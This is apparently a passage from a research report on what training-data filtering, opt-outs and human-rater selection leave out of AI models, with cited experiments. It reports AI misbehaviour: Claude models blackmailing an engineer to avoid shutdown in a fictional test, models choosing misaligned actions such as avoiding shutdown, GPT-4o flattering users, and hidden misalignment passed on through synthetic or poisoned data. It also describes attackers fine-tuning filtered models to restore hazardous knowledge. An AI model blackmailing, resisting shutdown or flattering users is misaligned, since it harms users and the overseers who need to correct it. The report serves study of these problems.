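The size and content of FineWeb-Edu depend heavily on a single threshold. Its classifier rates pages for educational value from 0 to 5. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), its developers trained small models on data selected at different thresholds and chose 3 because it gave the best average benchmark score. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that this threshold leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. Choosing 3 over 2 therefore excluded 4.1 trillion tokens. The resulting dataset has a larger share of education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share of business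 and entertainment.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) suggests that the classifier scores documents partly on style. Rephrasing documents in Wikipedia's style raised their mean score from 1.19 to 1.49, with an increase in every subject. Both means are well below the threshold of 3, so rephrasing would probably keep only pages that were already near it from being filtered out.

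Classifiers meant to select for quality can shift a dataset in different ways. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted pages by topic and format and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed the mix of topics more than DCLM's did, while DCLM's favoured a wider range of formats. *SmolLM2* (2025) traces DCLM's preferences to the examples of good text used to train its classifier, which were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

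Developers filtering other languages also have to decide whether rules designed for English make sense. A limit on average word length that suits English might remove good text in a language with long compound words. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a multilingual dataset, adjusted this limit and several others for each language and compared models trained on the results. It kept some rules fixed, including a minimum of 50 words. It reports how much text each method removes but does not examine whose writing is lost, and audits as detailed as *AboutMe* remain rare outside English.

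### Pages that Common Crawl never fetched

All these audits start from pages that a crawler collected, so they miss any exclusion that happened earlier. Common Crawl cannot fetch the whole web, so it gives priority to domains with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links it takes to reach a domain from others. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices favour older, well-linked institutional sources in English.

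Lawenda provides a rough measure of how much of the web Common Crawl misses. The share of registered domains recorded in Common Crawl's releases from July to September 2026 ranged from 13.4% for German domains to 23.7% for Slovak ones. Many registered domains have no working site, but of 7,787 working sites in a random Slovak sample, 5,777 were also absent. Only 2.75% of the absent sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler by name. Most of the others were probably missing because the crawler did not find them or gave them low priority, though some may have blocked all crawlers. Older releases may contain some of the absent sites.

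### How much of the web now refuses

Opt-outs remove a different part of the web. The main study of their effect on AI datasets is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. It covers about 14,000 domains whose pages appear in C4, RefinedWeb or Dolma, combining the largest sources in each dataset with a random sample of 10,000 domains found in all three. The researchers used the Internet Archive to track the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

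In mid-2023, sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler supplied about 1% of the tokens in these datasets. By April 2024, such sites supplied 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among the news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

These figures are estimates of what a new crawl would lose if it honoured every refusal. They do not measure removals, since C4's pages date from 2019 and copies of the dataset still contain them. The estimates are also too high for any single developer, because a site that bars only OpenAI counts as restricted even though Meta could still use it. Among C4's largest sources, OpenAI's crawlers were barred from 25.9% of tokens and Meta's from 4.1%.

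Terms of service restricted far more text, about 43% of C4 (±15 percentage points). Crawlers mostly ignore these terms because the terms are written for people. Some robots.txt files also don't match what their owners seem to want. In 4.5% of cases, sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise but not ClaudeBot, the name it does use.

Later studies cover different sites:

| Study and date of data | Sites | Share that refuse |
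|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | 2,000 largest sources in each dataset | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | Random sample from the datasets | 3.4% |
| *Web Crawler Restrictions*, August–September 2025 | Top million sites | 10.6% block GPTBot |
| *Web Crawler Restrictions*, August–September 2025 | Top thousand sites | 25.2% block GPTBot |
| Lawenda, October 2026 | Sites in five countries recorded by Common Crawl | 0.70% to 3.82% |

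The rows do not form a trend, because the studies define refusal differently and sample different parts of the web. They all find, however, that popular sites refuse much more often than others. In Lawenda's data, sites on a list of popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) also found news sites that barred every popular AI crawler except one, which they allowed because of a licensing deal.

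*The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) reports a higher figure, with 71 of the world's 200 most visited domains blocking all robots. But a crawler with its own entry in robots.txt follows that entry instead of the general rule, so some of these sites may still admit chosen crawlers. According to an overview in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), rules against AI crawlers surged early and then grew more slowly, and a few sites now invite these crawlers.

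If developers honour these refusals, their web data will contain less news and forum discussion and relatively more text from companies and shops. Several quality filters have the opposite effect, because they favour news and penalise shops. The combined effect on a dataset depends on the order and strength of the steps, and none of these audits measured it.

### The case for filtering, and the limits for closed models

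Filtered data usually produce better models for the same computing budget, so developers have a good reason to filter. In *Organize the Web*, classifiers' choices gave clearly better results than random selection from the same mix of topics and formats, so classifiers do more than favour certain subjects. Better filters can also remove less of a document. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) removed poor lines instead of whole documents, and small models trained on the result did better on a standard test with up to 25% less data.

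Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would rather keep their work out of training, so exclusion is not always a loss to the people excluded. The audits cannot identify these authors, so they count welcome and unwanted exclusions the same way.

The findings may not apply to the leading commercial models. Their developers add licensed and synthetic data, combine filters in unknown ways, and may then repeat or reduce whole categories of data. Deas and colleagues could not study the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3 because it is unavailable. Commercial training data probably resembles the audited datasets to some degree, since many developers use similar sources and benchmarks, but nobody outside a company can tell how closely.

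Older disclosures sometimes allowed a better estimate of what filters removed. OpenAI described GPT-3's filter in enough detail for Gururangan and colleagues to build a working copy, but its summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't describe any filter in enough detail for outsiders to copy.

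## What training experiments show about leaving data out

Audits measure what a filter removes from a corpus, but measuring how the removal changes a model requires a training experiment. Researchers train two models of the same design on the same amount of text, leave one class of data out of one model's training set, and give both models the same tests. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the missing data are the likely cause.

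The effect of filtering is hard to judge without an unfiltered version of the same model for comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model on those genomes (trained it further on a small, specialised set) and improved some abilities that people could misuse. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is unclear how much the exclusion achieved.

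### Dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed public experiments on leaving data out. A team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 550 billion tokens each. The team wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public test of related but harmless facts, as a proxy for that knowledge.

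To build the filter, the team used a Llama model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version dropped every document containing at least two of them, removing 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a later, higher-quality part. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the later part and cleared nearly half of them, so only 4.96% of that part's documents were removed. The terms include "pathogen", so the strict version could easily remove a gardener's page on tuber rot.

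The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, though the best post-training safeguards lowered scores further. The team found no overall decline in unrelated abilities. It also had to repair the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%.

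Anyone who downloads a model can try to make it dangerous again by fine-tuning it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on their own models, and those trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid those safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

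Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied to them later. The team wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer, and the models did well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it never learned. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented models from using the passages this way. However, no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

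Anthropic tested a similar exclusion on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the share of above-chance performance that survived was:

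(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. But the unfiltered model also scored not far above guessing, so the result is little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise know a great deal. Anthropic describes the models' size only as "medium".

The same experiment shows why a description of a filter can mislead. Of the classifiers the team compared, one that relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted AI-written sample documents most accurately. But when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. A developer could truthfully report that it had used its most accurate classifier even though it had failed to exclude the hazardous knowledge.

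Developers can also filter out parts of a document instead of the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They chose medicine because the models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases, and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. For the largest model, dropping documents raised the loss on medical text as much as cutting the training computation about 30-fold. Hiding only the medical words and phrases raised it as much as a cut of more than 7,000-fold.

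This method would defeat most of the ways outsiders look for exclusions. If the garden shop's page had a paragraph on treating rashes from handling dahlias, the filter would hide that paragraph and keep the rest. The developer could list the page as training data, and a membership query would show it as present. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes another method, in which the developer trains the model on the dangerous text but confines what it learns from that text to a small set of parameters, then deletes those parameters before release. A public summary would correctly list the text as used, although the released model had lost most of what it learned from it.

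How long an exclusion lasts is less certain than *Deep Ignorance* alone would suggest. Rathi and Radford found that restoring a model trained without medical documents took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as restoring one treated with a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. Hiding tokens instead of removing documents raised the figure to 13 times. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model of about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict such text as well as its unfiltered counterpart.

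These results may conflict less than they seem to. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly, which improves its predictions, but answering the questions in *Deep Ignorance* requires specific facts. A developer that describes an exclusion as durable would therefore need to say which test it used.

### Toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) measured a trade-off in filtering out toxic text. Removing about 9% of the Pile, an open corpus, based on toxicity scores reduced the paper's measure of toxic output by about 18%, but it also reduced the model's ability to recognise toxic text by about 1%.

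Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model that has read toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an earlier and smaller Ai2 model, on C4, the corpus that Google had cleaned with a word blocklist. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxic output. One of them, steering, shifts the model's internal activity while it writes. An automated tool rated the results from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text:

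| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on comparisons between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before correction but less toxic after every kind of correction, though the gap was small when the correction used example answers. Strong steering also made it worse at predicting text in general. Weak steering did little damage and still left it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra examples gave the model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which made the concept easier to suppress. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data,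 and they advise developers to find the best level for their own models by experiment.

To reconcile this with their own success, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but poorly for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. The results so far fit this explanation. If they are right, a statement such as "we removed harmful content" covers two kinds of exclusion with quite different effects, and a reader would need to know how much of the removed text was dangerous knowledge and how much was abuse.

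Filtering out knowledge can also make a model harder to control, depending on the method. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with individual tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained on data with whole documents removed barely distinguished between the two kinds of question and refused many ordinary ones.

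### Text about AI

A developer might also want to exclude text about AI itself. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, in the hope that models would be less able and less inclined to do so.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. They used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline and trained three others of the same size. For one, they used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the unfiltered data plus AI-generated documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

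Each model then faced 4,174 situations with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers would want, such as avoiding shutdown. The team had written the extra documents to match the situations it took from articles, and held back those it took from textbooks to see whether the effects carried over:

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
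|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Leaving out text about AI made the models behave better, but adding good examples helped far more and required no exclusion. The advantage persisted after post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan.

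The experiment had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so the team could not repeat runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Adding the good examples also lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

Anthropic has since found a related effect in its commercial models. In tests using a fictional scenario, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to expectations about AI formed in pretraining, probably in part from science fiction. The researchers trained a model further on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model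 should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that adding text about AI can influence a large model, but not that removing science fiction would have had the same effect.

Developers should disclose this kind of exclusion even if it makes a model safer. Text about AI includes news coverage, research and criticism of the companies that train the models. A person who asks a chatbot about the risks of AI would want to know if its developer had removed much of the writing on that subject. Neither the EU form nor the California statement clearly requires the developer to disclose this.

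### Licences and opt-outs

Copyright exclusions can remove much more text than safety filters do. The Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues published in 2025, includes only openly licensed and public-domain text. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one with one trillion tokens and the other with two trillion, and found them competitive with Meta's first two Llama models of similar size and computing budget. Meta's models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out unlicensed text, but it suggests that small models can do without it.

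The opt-out study *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* used matched models with 1.5 billion parameters. It found that models trained without opted-out pages could still perform well on general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers lowered results in specialised fields such as biomedicine. A single average score could hide that loss, so a developer that honours opt-outs would help its customers by reporting results for the subjects in which it removed the most data.

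### Effects that the content does not reveal

All these experiments assume that someone can recognise the data to exclude by reading them, which is not true of some synthetic data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes took on the obsession, although its training data never mentioned the animal, an effect known as subliminal learning. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that violent tendencies can pass between models in the same way.

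Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The same paper notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA was responsible for those results.

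Google DeepMind researchers have met a similar problem in Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in the same kind of contrived test that Anthropic used. Removing post-training examples that displayed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly badly. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts whose removal made no difference to the trait. When they kept those prompts but had a different model write the answers, the trait disappeared.

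In these cases, which model wrote the answers mattered more than their topics. The EU form asks developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data, and those names may therefore be more useful than a long description of the data.

Datasets can also interact. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on data that had little effect alone but caused bad behaviour when mixed with clean data. In one test, a particular instruction led to misaligned answers 7% of the time after training on the bad examples alone and 16% after training on the mixture. Datasheets and similar formats describe one dataset at a time, so they could miss such a problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass an automated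 safety screen and still misalign a small model.

### Whether publishing a safety filter would undo it

Developers have a safety reason, as well as any competitive one, to keep some filters secret. An exact list of blocked terms could help someone collect the missing material, and the removed documents would be a ready-made dataset for fine-tuning. Someone with a copy of the classifier could also test harmful text against it until some got through.

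O'Brien and colleagues provide some support for this concern, because they think good data is likely to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, while the makers of the WMDP tests and datasets reported spending over $200,000 on them. A developer that published its removed documents would save an attacker much of that expense.

Yet the same team published its filtering code, models and training data, and withheld only the documents that the filter had removed. Its starting corpus is also public, so someone who ran the code on it could probably recover much of what the team withheld. In a companion blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team explains that it could be "relatively transparent" because the filtered knowledge was a harmless stand-in. That makes its openness a weaker precedent for a company that removes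 real instructions for making a weapon, since the company has more to protect.

The security argument therefore justifies withholding the removed documents, and perhaps the exact terms and the classifier, for a narrow class of dangerous knowledge. It doesn't justify withholding a filter's subject, the share of data removed, the error rate or the effect on the model. Chen and colleagues published the subject and effect of Anthropic's filter without giving anyone a list of documents to look for. They included its threshold, 0.939, which is of little use without the classifier. Evo 2's developers also disclosed which group of viruses they had left out.

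Most developers disclose less. O'Brien and colleagues examined statements from several leading companies that mentioned filtering for harmful content. None gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is similar. Its developers mention removing duplicates, personal data, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and say that future filters will target individual harms.

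Secrecy also carries a risk, because the same methods can remove facts and opinions. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a simple keyword rule can keep a historical event out of a model, and that filters built on language models can remove a whole viewpoint. Other developers who use a public dataset can inherit such gaps without knowing it. Naming a filter's subject would usually let readers tell whether it targets weapons or politics, and would give an attacker very little help.

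### From small models to the largest

The largest models in these pretraining experiments have about 7 billion parameters, apart from Anthropic's, whose size is unknown. Tice and colleagues describe their own models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial systems. Some of the findings are more likely than others to carry over to systems of that size.

There is some evidence that filtering out knowledge works better in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily with model size. But their largest model was small, and they removed a broad subject rather than a few dangerous facts. Larger models also needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge.

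Large models may also learn more than small ones from the material that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Today's leading models can also search the web, and *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models readily use information they are given. For these systems, excluding data from training probably offers less protection than the small-model results suggest, unless the developer also restricts what the model can look up.

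The findings about behaviour are better supported at larger scale, because Kutasov and colleagues worked with Claude, and Engels and Nanda with Gemini. However, both teams changed the data used after pretraining, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer removed the same kind of text from the start. Exact figures, such as the best proportion of toxic text, are unlikely to transfer.

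Only a few companies can afford to train matched pairs of very large models. Any developer that tested a filter on smaller models before adopting it already has results like those Chen and colleagues published, and could release those results without releasing the filter.

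## What is known about human raters, their instructions and user data

In post-training, a developer selects people's judgments as well as text. The resulting exclusions are harder to trace because rejected raters never produced any data.

### How a rater's choice becomes a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. A second model, the reward model, learned to score answers in a way that predicted these choices. Finally, OpenAI trained the main model to write answers that the reward model would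 score highly.

The reward model turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. The formula has no term for who made each choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the formula assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences.

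Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot whether dahlia tubers can stay in the ground over winter. One answer is a short "yes", and the other explains that it depends on the frost. Six of ten raters prefer the longer answer, so the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(6/4), or about 0.41.

Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With the best trade-off between reward and penalty, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(gap/β). The table assumes that the two answers were equally likely at first and that β is 0.2:

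| What the developer does | Recorded choices, longer to shorter | Score gap | Longer answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all ten raters | 6 to 4 | +0.41 | 88% |
| Drops three raters who preferred the longer answer | 3 to 4 | −0.29 | 19% |
| Records only the majority's choice | 1 to 0 | Grows as training continues | Close to 100% |

When six of ten raters prefer one answer and four prefer another, dropping three of the six reverses the preference the model learns. A majority vote preserves the majority's preference but leaves no record of the four who disagreed, so nobody who later examines the data can tell they existed. Even when the developer keeps all ten raters, the 60–40 split becomes 88–12 in the model's answers.

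### What developers could disclose

To understand what a developer left out at this stage, a reader would need to know:

- who the raters are, which languages they speak and how the developer screened them
- their instructions, including which tasks to skip and which goal comes first when two conflict
- the vendor that hired them, their pay and their working conditions
- how many people judge each answer, and how the developer settles disagreements
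- whose ratings the developer removed afterwards
- which signals from users count, and how heavily.

Developers could disclose all of this without publishing the ratings themselves. The disclosure criteria in the Foundation Model Transparency Index already include some of it, such as the instructions, pay, location and legal protections of the workers behind a developer's five largest sources of new human data.

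OpenAI disclosed much about the human raters for InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after testing how closely candidates' judgments matched those of its own researchers. It looked for roughly 75% agreement on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers. It also asked candidates for which cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers treated the cutoffs as flexible and made the final selection subjectively.

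People who often disagreed with OpenAI's researchers were therefore less likely to influence the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, in which raters extend the designers' judgment. It finds the same approach in earlier papers, including one whose researchers aimed for summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment.

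OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first when they judged training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The paper explains this difference, but the instructions in its appendix are from the final tests, so a reader who looked only at those would get the priorities for the training data backwards.

The paper names dozens of raters in its acknowledgements but gives less information about their backgrounds. Only 19 answered an anonymous survey, and of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so disagreement between raters can't be measured for most of them. When more than one rater judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

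OpenAI also checked whether its selection of raters had distorted the results. It hired a second group without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This is some evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of the first 40 raters. But both groups came from the same vendors, and InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that even very different raters might have preferred it.

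### What developers disclose now

OpenAI now publishes much less about its raters. The training data section of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", but not how many trainers there were, where they lived or what OpenAI told them to do. The company's summary for GPT-6 Astra adds only that OpenAI and its vendors create data for "a wide variety of tasks".

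Other large developers leave similar gaps. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined three years of documents about six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The companies mostly explained the form of the ratings, such as a choice between two answers, but said little about how they selected and trained raters or filtered the results. It was often unclear who had chosen the goals, and the companies rarely specified which took priority when goals conflicted. Chalkidis was particularly concerned that recent documents omit how developers collect human feedback, which hides the people who do the work.

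Academics leave out many of the same details, so trade secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used an AI model to extract information about 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers on language technology. The papers often reported how researchers recruited annotators, but frequently omitted the annotators' pay, backgrounds and language skills, and how the researchers resolved disagreements. Reporting has improved since 2018. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed studies in which people judged long AI-written texts, and found that only about 30% of papers described how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

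### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given one unusually detailed account of a decision about user feedback, because the decision went badly. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

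In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Its longer explanation of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reveals that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

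A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while users' clicks give them 0 and 3:

| Weight of main signal and clicks | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Training now rewards flattery, although the developer has removed no data and changed no rating. A list of the data sources would be the same with or without this change.

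OpenAI had some warning before it released the update, because some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically identified flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it. The standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

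The account covers the signal, the reason for adding it and the decision to release the model. It leaves out who made that decision, how much weight the clicks had and what share of users click. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish results for a version trained without the new signal, so it is hard to tell how much the clicks contributed compared with the update's other changes, such as those to memory.

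Public criticism may have encouraged the fuller account. In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison recalls criticising the first explanation as "relatively thin" and compares the second to a good report on a technical outage. In the second explanation, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials go well, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations.

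### How much the choice of raters matters

The largest effects in recent studies come from several choices, including who the raters are. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the answers. The ranking of models depended on whom they asked. One model fell seven places when they counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite of the four on offer.

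Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose rather than 100 representative Americans, average satisfaction across the whole population tended to be higher, but non-white people were worse off, which a developer that reported only the average would miss.

To see whether such differences carry over into a trained model, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned seven models on them. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings then produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect:

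| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

The quantity of data may explain part of this pattern. Keeping every rating leaves more examples to learn from, whereas requiring full agreement discards most answers, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of them. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both give one result per answer. Ali and colleagues tested only prompts related to gender and had another AI model score most of the results, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

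Developers can have good reasons to drop ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, especially on unfamiliar questions about values. Someone who rates equivalent items very differently may be adding noise. But removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. A filter meant only to remove careless work can therefore change what the model learns to treat as harmful. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, warns that cleaning data after it has been rated can remove minority views a second time.

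Raters also cannot choose an answer they are not shown. A person grieving for a relative might want a religious message of comfort, but if all four answers are secular, the data will record a preference for one of those. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences along two broad dimensions of values. Just 15% of sets of four answers produced in the usual way included one that reflected traditional values.

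When the team asked a single model for four answers representing "diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons, which they published. A developer could recruit a representative group of raters and still exclude many of their views through the answers it shows them, so it would also need to disclose how it generated those answers.

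Not every study finds that raters' backgrounds matter. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday situations, and their tendencies were consistent across the demographic groups recorded. The effect of background probably depends on the subject, since people may differ more over toxicity or religion than over how to behave at work. This is a reason to report results by subject as well as by group.

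### The people who do the work

Journalists have uncovered details about data workers that developers did not publish. In January 2023, *Time* reported that the outsourcing company Sama paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The labels would help train a tool to detect toxic text, and OpenAI could also use the tool to remove such text from training data. The workers thus helped determine what a filter would exclude, using categories that OpenAI had set.

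The InstructGPT raters were more positive. In the same survey of 19 people, they generally said they enjoyed the work and were paid fairly, though some found the tasks repetitive. They were a different group doing different work, and people with complaints may have been less willing to answer a survey from their client.

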